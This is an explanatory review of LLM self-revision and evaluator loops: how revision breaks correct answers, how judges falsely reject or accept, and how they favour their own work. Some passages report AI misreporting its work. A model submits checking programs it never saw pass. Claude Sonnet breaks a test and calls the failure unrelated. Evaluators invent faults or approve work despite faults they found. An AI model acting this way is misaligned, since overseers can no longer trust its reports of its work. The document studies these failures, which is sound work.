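Instructions to be more critical tend to raise both rates together. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B in their 2024 study: one that just asked the question again, one that encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one that told the model to look for mistakes. On GSM8K they got these rates:

| Prompt | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
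| Ask again | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| Encourage confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | 84% |
| Look for mistakes | 47.9% | 22.3% | 68% |

Telling the model to look for mistakes added 3 points to the recovery rate and 14 to the harm rate. The model started at 71.0% accuracy, so by the formula this prompt would turn a 7-point gain into a 2-point loss. On BoolQ, the same prompt more than doubled the recovery rate, from 29.8% to 62.3%, and more than tripled the harm rate, from 14.0% to 45.4%.

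Zhang found much the same with newer models. Eleven models revised a fixed set of BoolQ answers under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five instructions lowered accuracy on average. The smallest loss came from a neutral request to double-check the answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Pushing models harder to switch added more errors than corrections.

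The two rates can change independently, however. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, its harm rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision went from lowering accuracy by 6.2 points to raising it by 0.2. A harm rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in a round, so the 6.2-point loss presumably built up over several rounds. Because revision produced almost no benefit even with the improved prompt, a model like that can skip it and save the compute.

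The effect of revision also varies between models given the same prompt. In the 2024 measurements on GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its errors but broke 3.2% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Qwen2.5-72B repaired 7.5% of its errors and broke 0.1% of its correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 95.9%. At that level of accuracy, preserving correct answers matters more than repairing errors.

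Extra material in the reviser's prompt can make a model break many more working programs. Reitich took 357 short Python programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that passed all their tests, and asked the same model to revise them. The model broke 28. When the prompt also included a Mistral model's material on the task, it broke 100. Because all of the programs already worked, this experiment can't show whether the extra material would have helped to repair faulty ones.

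External feedback from a weaker model can make a strong generator less accurate. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama and Mistral each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again while seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, because Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones.

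The rates therefore depend on the model, prompt, task and input. A developer can measure them by running the loop on a sample of questions with known answers and recording whether each answer was correct before and after. The sample needs to be large because only answers that were wrong before the loop count toward the recovery rate. If a model is initially right 95% of the time, 200 questions produce about ten errors, so one more or one fewer repair changes the estimated recovery rate by about 10 percentage points.

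### Revising only some answers

Revision lowers accuracy only by making correct answers wrong, so the obvious remedy is to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang tested this with a *gate*, a small statistical classifier that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. Its inputs include the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the answer's length and whether the answer was in the required format. It learns from examples with known answers which of these features predict useful revisions and which predict harmful ones. The gate runs before the second call to the model, so blocking a revision also saves that call.

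| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate did best with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where it turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. Even there, it let through 106 revisions that broke correct answers, along with 276 that repaired wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising every answer. Comparing only with the first answers would have made the gate appear responsible for the whole 26-point gain. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate eliminated the entire benefit of revision.

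Zhang then had a program pick one of the three policies for each model and benchmark. On BoolQ, where always revising usually did harm, the program chose the gate for 24 of 28 models. On GSM8K it chose the gate for 11 models, always revising for 11 and never revising for 6. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. For the median model, it used 56.5% fewer tokens than always revising on BoolQ, 30% fewer on GSM8K and 2% fewer on Corr2Cause.

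Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm for every model that the gate's training examples were separate from its test questions. Zhang also left out the leading commercial models, which make fewer errors, so a gate has less room to improve their accuracy.

A simpler rule, which needs no classifier, is to measure the two rates separately for each kind of task and revise only where the formula gives a gain. Reitich applied this rule to Llama 3.2 working from Mistral's solutions and estimated a loss at every level of difficulty, so the rule was never to revise. On new problems, not revising kept accuracy at 84.9%, whereas revising everything would have cut it to 64.9%.

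These comparisons give repaired and broken answers equal weight, but in many jobs they don't matter equally. If breaking a correct answer is k times as bad as failing to repair a wrong one, revision is worthwhile only when (1 − A)R is greater than k × AH. Olmo-3.1-32B's revisions on BoolQ clearly raised accuracy, repairing 96 answers and breaking 40. But a developer who considered a broken answer three times as bad as an unrepaired one would do better to keep the first answers.

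## Evaluators that reject everything

Zhang's gate used a small statistical classifier to choose which answers to revise. In an evaluator-optimizer loop, a language model makes that choice, and some of these evaluators approve almost nothing. The loop then revises correct answers as well as wrong ones until it runs out of rounds. It returns either its last draft or nothing.

A loop can reject every draft for several reasons. The evaluator may fail to recognise a correct answer. Its instructions may set a condition that no draft can meet, as in Anthropic's sample code, where a draft passes only if the evaluator has nothing left to suggest. Or the harness may record a crash as a rejection. All of these produce the same log, a run of rejections, and so does a good evaluator when every draft is wrong.

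### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

The most detailed measurements come from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds, chosen because a program can check any proposed answer:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24
- graph coloring: color the points of a network so that no two linked points match
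- Blocksworld: plan the moves that rearrange some stacks of blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same kind of planning, with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones such as "succumb" and "pain"

GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a separate call to GPT-4, the evaluator, judged it. If the evaluator approved, the loop stopped. Otherwise GPT-4 received all its earlier answers with the criticism of each and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the evaluator with a *sound verifier*, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. For graph coloring, this was a few lines of code that compared the colors at the two ends of each link.

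| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique loop | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, reports only that the answer is wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, reports every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound verifier, up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
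| Sound verifier, up to 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, and the sound verifier raised it on all of them. In the last two rows, the program repeated the original question, without feedback or any mention of earlier attempts, until the verifier approved an answer. This plain resampling kept most of the gain and used far fewer tokens because the prompt never grew. Extra attempts did not help without the verifier. Taking the most common of 15 answers gave accuracies of 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, about the same as a single answer.

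Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism mattered little. In Blocksworld, however, accurate criticism did help GPT-4 repair a plan. Naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%.

To see why self-critique failed, the researchers measured how often GPT-4 misjudged proposed answers.

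| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (21%) | 320 of 3,071 (10%) |
| Graph coloring | 113 of 118 (96%) | 25 of 382 (7%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15%) | 64 of 345 (19%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

(The Blocksworld counts don't add up to the overall accuracy that the paper gives for that task, so its two rates are less certain than the others.)

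Overall accuracy would not have shown the problem. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colorings correctly, but 382 of the 500 colorings were wrong, so an evaluator that rejected them all unread would have scored 76.4%. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 79.6%, and rejecting everything would have scored 79.4%.

GPT-4 invented many of the faults it reported. When criticizing colorings, it referred to links that weren't in the network and misstated the colors of points. In the planning tasks, it often misjudged whether an action was possible at that stage of the plan. In one Game of 24 test, every expression equaled 24. GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%, so it sometimes got 24 and still rejected the expression.

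This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and later models have been more successful at improving their own plans. The rates above are useful mainly because they are complete enough to show how an evaluator's two kinds of mistake determine what a loop returns.

### The chance of acceptance

Let A be the chance that a draft is correct, c the share of correct drafts that the evaluator accepts, and w the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. So c is 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and w is the false-acceptance rate. If every draft is a fresh, independent attempt, then

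```
chance of acceptance per round    s = A × c + (1 − A) × w
expected number of rounds         1 / s
share of accepted answers that
  are correct                     A × c / s
chance that n rounds end with
  nothing accepted                (1 − s)^n
```

The loop improves on a single answer only if accepted answers are correct more often than first drafts are. This means A × c / s must exceed A, so c must be greater than s. Since s is an average of c and w, this is true only when c is greater than w, meaning the evaluator is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. This condition doesn't depend on how often the evaluator rejects answers overall.

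These are the results for GPT-4's measured rates:

| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted (c) | 79% | 4.2% | 85% | 2.9% |
| Wrong drafts accepted (w) | 10% | 6.5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Chance of acceptance per round | 14% | 6.2% | 45% | 0.6% |
| Expected rounds | 7 | 16 | 2 | 167 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 29% | 11% | 75% | 19% |
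| Nothing accepted after 15 rounds | 11% | 38% | under 0.1% | 91% |

In graph coloring, the evaluator fails the condition because it accepts wrong colorings slightly more often than correct ones. An accepted answer would be right about 11% of the time, compared with 16% for a first guess. More rounds can't help, because answers accepted in later rounds would be no more likely to be right.

In Mystery Blocksworld, the evaluator meets the condition, and an accepted plan would be right about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for a first guess. That estimate is rough, since GPT-4 accepted only five of the 500 plans. Acceptance is so rare that 15 rounds would end without an accepted plan about 91% of the time, and a developer who waited for one would need 167 drafts on average.

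### Why the real loops did worse

Stechly and colleagues counted a problem as solved if GPT-4 had accepted a correct answer or if its latest draft was correct when time ran out. The formulas also predict that, by this measure, independent drafts would have scored much better than GPT-4 did.

| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted after 15 rounds | 26% | 13% | 75% | 5% |
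| Measured | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Part of the gap arises because problems differ in difficulty, which also causes the errors of the revision formula. If every Game of 24 puzzle had a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, 15 attempts with a sound verifier would solve 54% of them, but the real figure was 28%. On a puzzle that GPT-4 can't solve, the loop keeps going until the evaluator approves a wrong answer or the rounds run out.

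Unequal difficulty can't explain the graph coloring result, however. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would always color 16 of the 100 networks correctly and always fail on the other 84. The evaluator's verdicts would then make no difference, and the loop would score 16%. It actually scored 2%, so the later drafts must have been worse than the first ones. Stechly and colleagues also concluded from their records that the loop rejected most answers and then timed out on "a set of later, worse generations". GPT-4 wrote each of those drafts with a growing list of invented faults in its prompt.

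The evaluator's error rates may also have been higher inside the loop than in the table. For Game of 24, the researchers measured those rates on puzzles 1 to 1,000 of a list sorted by how long people need to solve them, but ran the loop on puzzles 901 to 1,000. A generator that sees past verdicts can also learn what the evaluator accepts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated answers can accumulate false acceptances when a generator adapts to it.

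The difference between a fresh attempt and a revision matters most for correct answers. If the program simply asks again, a false rejection wastes two calls and the next draft is as good as the last. If the generator revises the rejected answer, it may break it. With a harm rate H per revision, the chance that a correct answer gets approved before a revision breaks it is

```
c / (c + (1 − c) × H)
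```

With a harm rate of 5%, about 99% of correct answers survive if the evaluator accepts 79% of them, but only 45% survive if it accepts 4%. These figures leave out answers that are broken in a later round and then repaired. A harm rate that does little damage in one round therefore becomes serious when the evaluator keeps rejecting correct answers.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example in which one model correctly answered 17 to a counting problem about circles through sets of three points. A reviewing model said the reasoning was flawed and argued that the number must be smaller, citing the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles. In response, the first model changed its answer to 7.

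### Requiring more than one approval

As the earlier example of three evaluators showed, requiring several checks to agree stops more bad drafts but also more good ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the general law for what this costs. Suppose that a draft must pass t checks, that the checks err independently, and that one check costs v times as much as one draft. In the notation used above,

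```
chance of acceptance per draft    s = A × c^t + (1 − A) × w^t
accepted answers that are wrong   (1 − A) × w^t / s
expected drafts                   1 / s
expected cost, in drafts          (1 + t × v) / s
```

Each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by w/c. When c is greater than w, the odds improve with every check, but the loop needs more attempts. Here is the law applied to GPT-4's rates for Game of 24, with a check costing the same as a draft:

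| Checks that must agree | Accepted answers that are correct | Expected drafts | Expected calls in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 75% | 24 | 72 |
| 3 | 96% | 38 | 154 |

For graph coloring, where c is less than w, a second check lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 11% to 7% and raises the number of drafts the loop needs from 16 to about 257.

The same law applies to work done in steps, where each step builds on the last accepted one. If a share q of accepted steps are wrong, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. When q is 5%, a ten-step chain contains an error about 40% of the time. A developer may therefore want several checks per step in a long task, even if one is enough in a short task, but the added checks give the loop more chances to stall.

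Zhao and colleagues measured some of these quantities for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in autumn 2026, on long chains of arithmetic. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and a yes/no check cost 0.874 times as much as a solution. But the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single average did not describe the model's behaviour.

The law also assumes independent checks, which are hard to get. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes. Three approvals would then improve on one by much less than the table suggests, though they would also require fewer extra drafts.

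### When approval is impossible

The formulas assume that the evaluator returns a judgement. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, describe a system in which the evaluator often returned none. They built an agent to work on an open problem about how much of a two-way exchange of bits an adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. Earlier work had shown that some codes survive the loss of 3/5 of the exchange and that none survives the loss of 2/3.

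When the agent claimed a complete proof, the harness sent it to three evaluators: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three had to approve. If an evaluator crashed, ran out of turns or sent a reply the program couldn't read, the harness recorded a rejection. Each rule is sensible on its own, since a claim to have solved an open problem should require unanimous approval and a failed check shouldn't let an unexamined proof through.

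Over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve claimed proofs reached the evaluators and none passed. In ten of the twelve cases, even a flawless proof could not have passed because Claude's review had failed, eight times because the program found no readable output and twice because of an error in the connection to the model. The harness stored these failures in the same form as a rejection on the merits. The runs finished normally without a warning, and the researchers discovered the fault only when they analysed the traces.

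Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and reporting them immediately as errors. In the acceptance formula, a crashed evaluator has c and w both equal to zero. If acceptance requires a unanimous vote, one crashed evaluator makes both values zero for the whole panel, however good the other evaluators are.

The rejections also contaminated the agent's memory. The harness extracted useful lemmas (small proven statements) from the proofs and the evaluators' reviews, and saved them for later attempts. Because no proof passed, every review criticized a failed argument. Of the 93 saved lemmas, 24 came from these criticisms and were saved without their context. One corrected the arithmetic in a faulty proof but was saved as a fact about the problem. About 12% of the answers the agent later got from its memory cited at least one of these 24 lemmas. Xu and colleagues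 didn't test whether this made the later proofs worse.

Approval can also become impossible when the evaluator is a program. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, from changing a hotel booking to fixing a bug in a large codebase, and ran each program on hidden examples of valid and invalid work. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones.

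The benchmark's main score is the sum of those two percentages minus 100. Apart from runs that gave no verdict, this equals the difference between c and w, so a score of zero means the program's approval carries no information. Scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6 Astra. On average, all 19 models met the condition for a useful evaluator, though some only narrowly.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every example for their task, valid or not. The averages don't show this pattern. In a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the 222 programs rejected every example. If one of these programs were the evaluator for a task, the loop would run to its limit on every attempt at that task, though it would seem to work well on most other tasks.

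The researchers read the code of some of these programs to find the cause. One task was to handle a bank customer's card application and closure. GPT-6 Astra's program listed the permitted operations but left out a harmless lookup of past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the program rejected all nine. Another program had to recognise three office items in a shop order. Its list of office words lacked "headphones", so it counted only two items and rejected every valid solution.

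Eight programs of this kind rejected all 72 valid cases they were given. The model had tested each program on a solution it believed to be correct, had never seen the solution pass, and had submitted the program anyway, acknowledging this in its final message. Yin and colleagues chose these programs to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common the fault is.

### Prompts that ask for faults

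An evaluator in a loop has to supply criticism as well as a verdict, and asking for criticism can itself make a model reject more. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models short programs, some correct and some with a planted bug, and asked whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. This table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

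| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-4o's results changed far more than the other models', and for two models, asking for an explanation but no fix slightly reduced false rejections. But all five rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for a fix. The fullest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing a long critique can't have caused the rejections. More likely, asking for a fix implied that the program needed one, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

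Few of the rejections were about style. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% alleged a fault in the logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A generator is likely to act on objections like these.

The stricter prompts reduced false acceptances. On a second set of exercises, GPT-4o passed 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and none when asked to explain, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. Changing the model can produce the same tradeoff. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), switching an evaluation system called Archipelago to GPT-5.4 removed about 27 false acceptances per pass through the test material and added about 238 false rejections. The paper treats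 false rejection as the lesser problem when verdicts serve as rewards or benchmark scores, since it withholds credit from good work without rewarding bad work. False rejection does more harm in a loop, because the generator will try to fix work that was already good.

Some prompts go further and fix the number of faults in advance. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had GPT-5-chat draft a software project plan, list exactly three flaws in it and then revise it. They required three so that the model couldn't return an empty critique. In ten trials, the same model compared the revised plan with the draft and preferred the revision every time. They note that the model may have found three stylistic points instead of real problems, and that these comparisons can't show which it found.

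Their method makes one revision and stops, so it can't get stuck. We can only infer what would happen in a loop. An evaluator that must name three flaws in every draft, and may approve only a draft without flaws, can never approve a draft, so c and w are both zero. If the verdict doesn't depend on the list of flaws, the evaluator can approve a draft, but the generator still receives three requests to change an answer that may have needed none. The closest direct evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that Llama3-8B changed far more correct answers to wrong ones when told to look for mistakes.

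Reviewers also raise issues when no quota requires them to. The AI company Imbue ran a reviewing agent on 15 code changes that already passed all their tests (*How AI code review can make correct code worse*, 2026). The reviewer raised issues with eight of them. Six were requests for more tests, which were reasonable but didn't show that the code was wrong. After a second agent addressed the comments, one of the 15 changes no longer worked.

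In another of Imbue's examples, a reviewer asked only for extra tests on a correct fix to color-handling code. Claude Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test, and then dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. Imbue had originally instructed the generator to fix the issues identified. A simple change to that instruction, letting the generator skip any issue it wasn't confident of fixing safely, eliminated Sonnet's worst failures, and the exact wording made little difference.

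*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes that the evaluator first list what the code must do to meet the requirement, then check the code against each item. This reduced false rejections, presumably because the evaluator is less likely to reject code over something that isn't on the list. It won't help if the evaluator lists a requirement it invented.

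### When every attempt deserves rejection

An evaluator that rejects every draft may be performing correctly if the problem is hard enough. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is correct, and an evaluator accepts 80% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of the drafts it accepts will be correct, even though the same evaluator would be excellent on ordinary work.

Xu and colleagues' agent was probably in that position. In three of the twelve cases, Gemini approved a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected, and it described one of the three as "mathematically rigorous, complete". All three proofs gave the limit as exactly 2/3. A harness that relied on Gemini alone would have reported a solution three times. No expert has examined those proofs, but the problem remains open, so the broken panel was most likely right to reject all twelve attempts, although it would have rejected a correct proof too.

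Both outcomes occurred in one system, which Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProofCouncil*. One instance of GPT-5.5-Pro wrote and revised proofs while another criticised them. The critic usually kept its memory from round to round, and a proof passed only if a fresh critic with no history also approved it. The researchers entered the system in FirstProof, a contest with ten unpublished research problems and human referees.

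On the tenth problem, the critic with a memory approved seven versions of the proof, all of which the fresh critic rejected. The referees agreed with the fresh critic, finding partial progress that needed major revision. On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the system submitted the final version anyway, and the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions at most. If the system had been set to return only approved proofs, it would have lost one of its six successes.

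Schmitt and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only because referees read the proofs. A developer without referees can still test the evaluator separately by giving it an answer known to be correct. If it rejects that too, its other rejections are little evidence that those answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues had no proof of their open problem, but they could have sent the same three evaluators a published proof of a related result a few times. This would very likely have exposed the unreadable replies before the first long run.

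The test needs more than one correct answer, because an evaluator may accept the expected solution and reject every other valid one. VerifierBench includes two programs that did this when checking a fix to the plotting library Matplotlib. In GPT-6 Astra's own trials, the correct fixes all changed files in the library's main folder, and the programs passed them. The four hidden valid fixes also changed the 3D plotting code in a neighbouring folder, where the programs allowed no changes, so both programs rejected them.

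## Evaluators that approve too easily

False acceptances are harder to notice than false rejections because the loop stops early and reports success, just as it does with a good answer. If the evaluator rejects everything, the loop runs out of rounds and someone eventually checks the log.

An evaluator that approves every draft adds a call without improving the answer. In the notation used above, c and w both equal 1, so accepted answers are correct exactly as often as first drafts. The problem is harder to notice when the evaluator is only somewhat lenient. Suppose that 70% of drafts are correct and the evaluator accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 88% of accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, only 79% are. The more lenient loop also needs slightly fewer drafts on average (1.2 instead of 1.3), so a developer who watches only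 cost and completion will prefer it.

### Anthropic's harness experiments

In March 2026 Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote about spending several months getting Claude to design attractive web pages and build whole applications on its own. Agents that graded their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can check quality, but agents also sometimes misjudged work that could be checked.

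Giving the evaluation to a separate agent didn't fix this. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds the verdicts seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

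Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator four written criteria for scoring web pages: coherence of design, originality, technical execution and ease of use. The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. Examples with detailed scores showed the evaluator what each level looked like and kept its standards from drifting between rounds. Before scoring, the evaluator clicked around the live page and took screenshots using Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a web browser.

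Applications needed stricter rules. Each criterion had a minimum score, and work that missed any minimum failed, so an attractive interface couldn't make up for a broken feature. Before each stretch of work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The agreement for a game's level editor listed 27 criteria. Agreeing beforehand makes it harder for the evaluator to excuse a fault later, because it has already accepted that the feature must work.

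Unlike the writer in Anthropic's "outcomes" feature, the generator saw the design criteria from the start. Even before any feedback, its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from the criteria and not from the loop. The criteria also described the best designs as "museum quality", which had the side effect of pushing different pages towards the same look.

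### What the runs cost and produced

The web design runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off. After each evaluation, the generator could refine its design or abandon it. On a site for a Dutch art museum, it spent nine rounds on a polished dark landing page, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explore by walking through doorways. Rajasekaran admired that change. But designs tended to become more complicated with each round, whether or not they improved, and he regularly preferred a middle draft to the last one.

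For the first application, a program for making retro video games, Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost over 20 times as much and produced playable games, though the character sank into platforms and a wall too high to jump blocked one level.

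That comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The harness also had a planning agent, which expanded the request into 16 features and drew on Anthropic's instructions for good interface design. When Rajasekaran later cut the harness back radically, its performance fell, and it was hard to tell which of the removed parts had mattered.

The second application was a music production program, built with Opus 4.6 for about $124 in four hours. The generator tested its work before handing it over, yet the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After the next round, it found that the record button still captured no sound. Rajasekaran eventually put together a short song with the finished program, but Claude can't hear, so it couldn't judge the music itself.

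By then Rajasekaran had dropped the evaluations between stages and kept only those at the end, because the stronger model no longer needed checking on easier work.

There were only a few runs, and Rajasekaran, who built the harness, also judged them. Rajasekaran had tuned the evaluator towards the same personal judgement, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either was right. The playable game is better evidence, because anyone can check whether a character moves.

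In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) used a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. Six rounds of rewriting its rubric brought only limited improvement, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output. The judge gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that show only when the code runs. Rajasekaran's evaluator could run the program, which may partly explain why tuning it worked better. Wahi's reference scores were also imperfect, because people had scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the rest.

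### Why evaluators are lenient

Evaluators can be lenient toward any model's work. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade one another's answers. Most of the average grades fell between 0.90 and 1, the top of the scale.

The study's main subject was *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others. A model that gives itself the highest grades may simply have written the best answers, so the researchers needed an independent measure of quality. Three trained people scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. A statistical model then separated each judge's grades into parts:

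```
judge's grade = judge's general level
              + slope × human score
              + bonus if the answer is its own
              + bonus if a related model wrote it
```

In a simulated example, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the answer is the judge's own. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. The full model also allows for differences between the qualities.

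GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus and also favored related models. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bonus, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. So self-preference is common but not universal, at least among these older models. The estimates depend on the human scores, which were noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28 out of 1. If the human scores miss a real difference in quality, that difference can appear as bias in the estimates.

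Precise criteria don't stop models from favoring their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge pass/fail criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether some code would pass a given test. They measured how often each judge passed answers that had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

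| Judge | Verdicts on code that were right | Ratio for its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |

Eight of the 12 judges clearly favored their own output on code, but only two did on the writing instructions. On medical advice, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference was stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

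GPT-5 has the highest accuracy, but also the highest ratio between the rate at which it passes its own failures and the rate at which it passes other models' failures. This ratio can be large even when both rates are small. A judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20, but most of its verdicts are still right. A judge may pass more of its own failures because a model that misread a problem while writing the code may well misread it again while checking.

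When the evaluator and generator share a model, the evaluator judges only that model's work, so the false-acceptance rate that matters is the rate on the model's own mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a developer measured a false-acceptance rate of 30% on other models' mistakes, but the true rate on the generator's own mistakes was 45%. Then 83% of accepted answers would be correct, not the 88% the developer would expect. A developer who tests an evaluator with wrong answers should collect them from the generator, because mistakes that a person plants may be easier for the evaluator to catch.

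A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Asking for more reasoning effort did not reduce it on the writing instructions.

### Favoritism or shared ignorance

A model judging answers may prefer its own wrong answer because it favors itself or because it can't tell which answer is right. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured the probability that a judge chose its own answer when it was worse than a competing model's. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model. If the judge preferred the substitute just as often, authorship could not explain the preference.

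When four earlier studies were repeated with this comparison added, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. On open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, but only 7 percentage points of that depended on its having written them.

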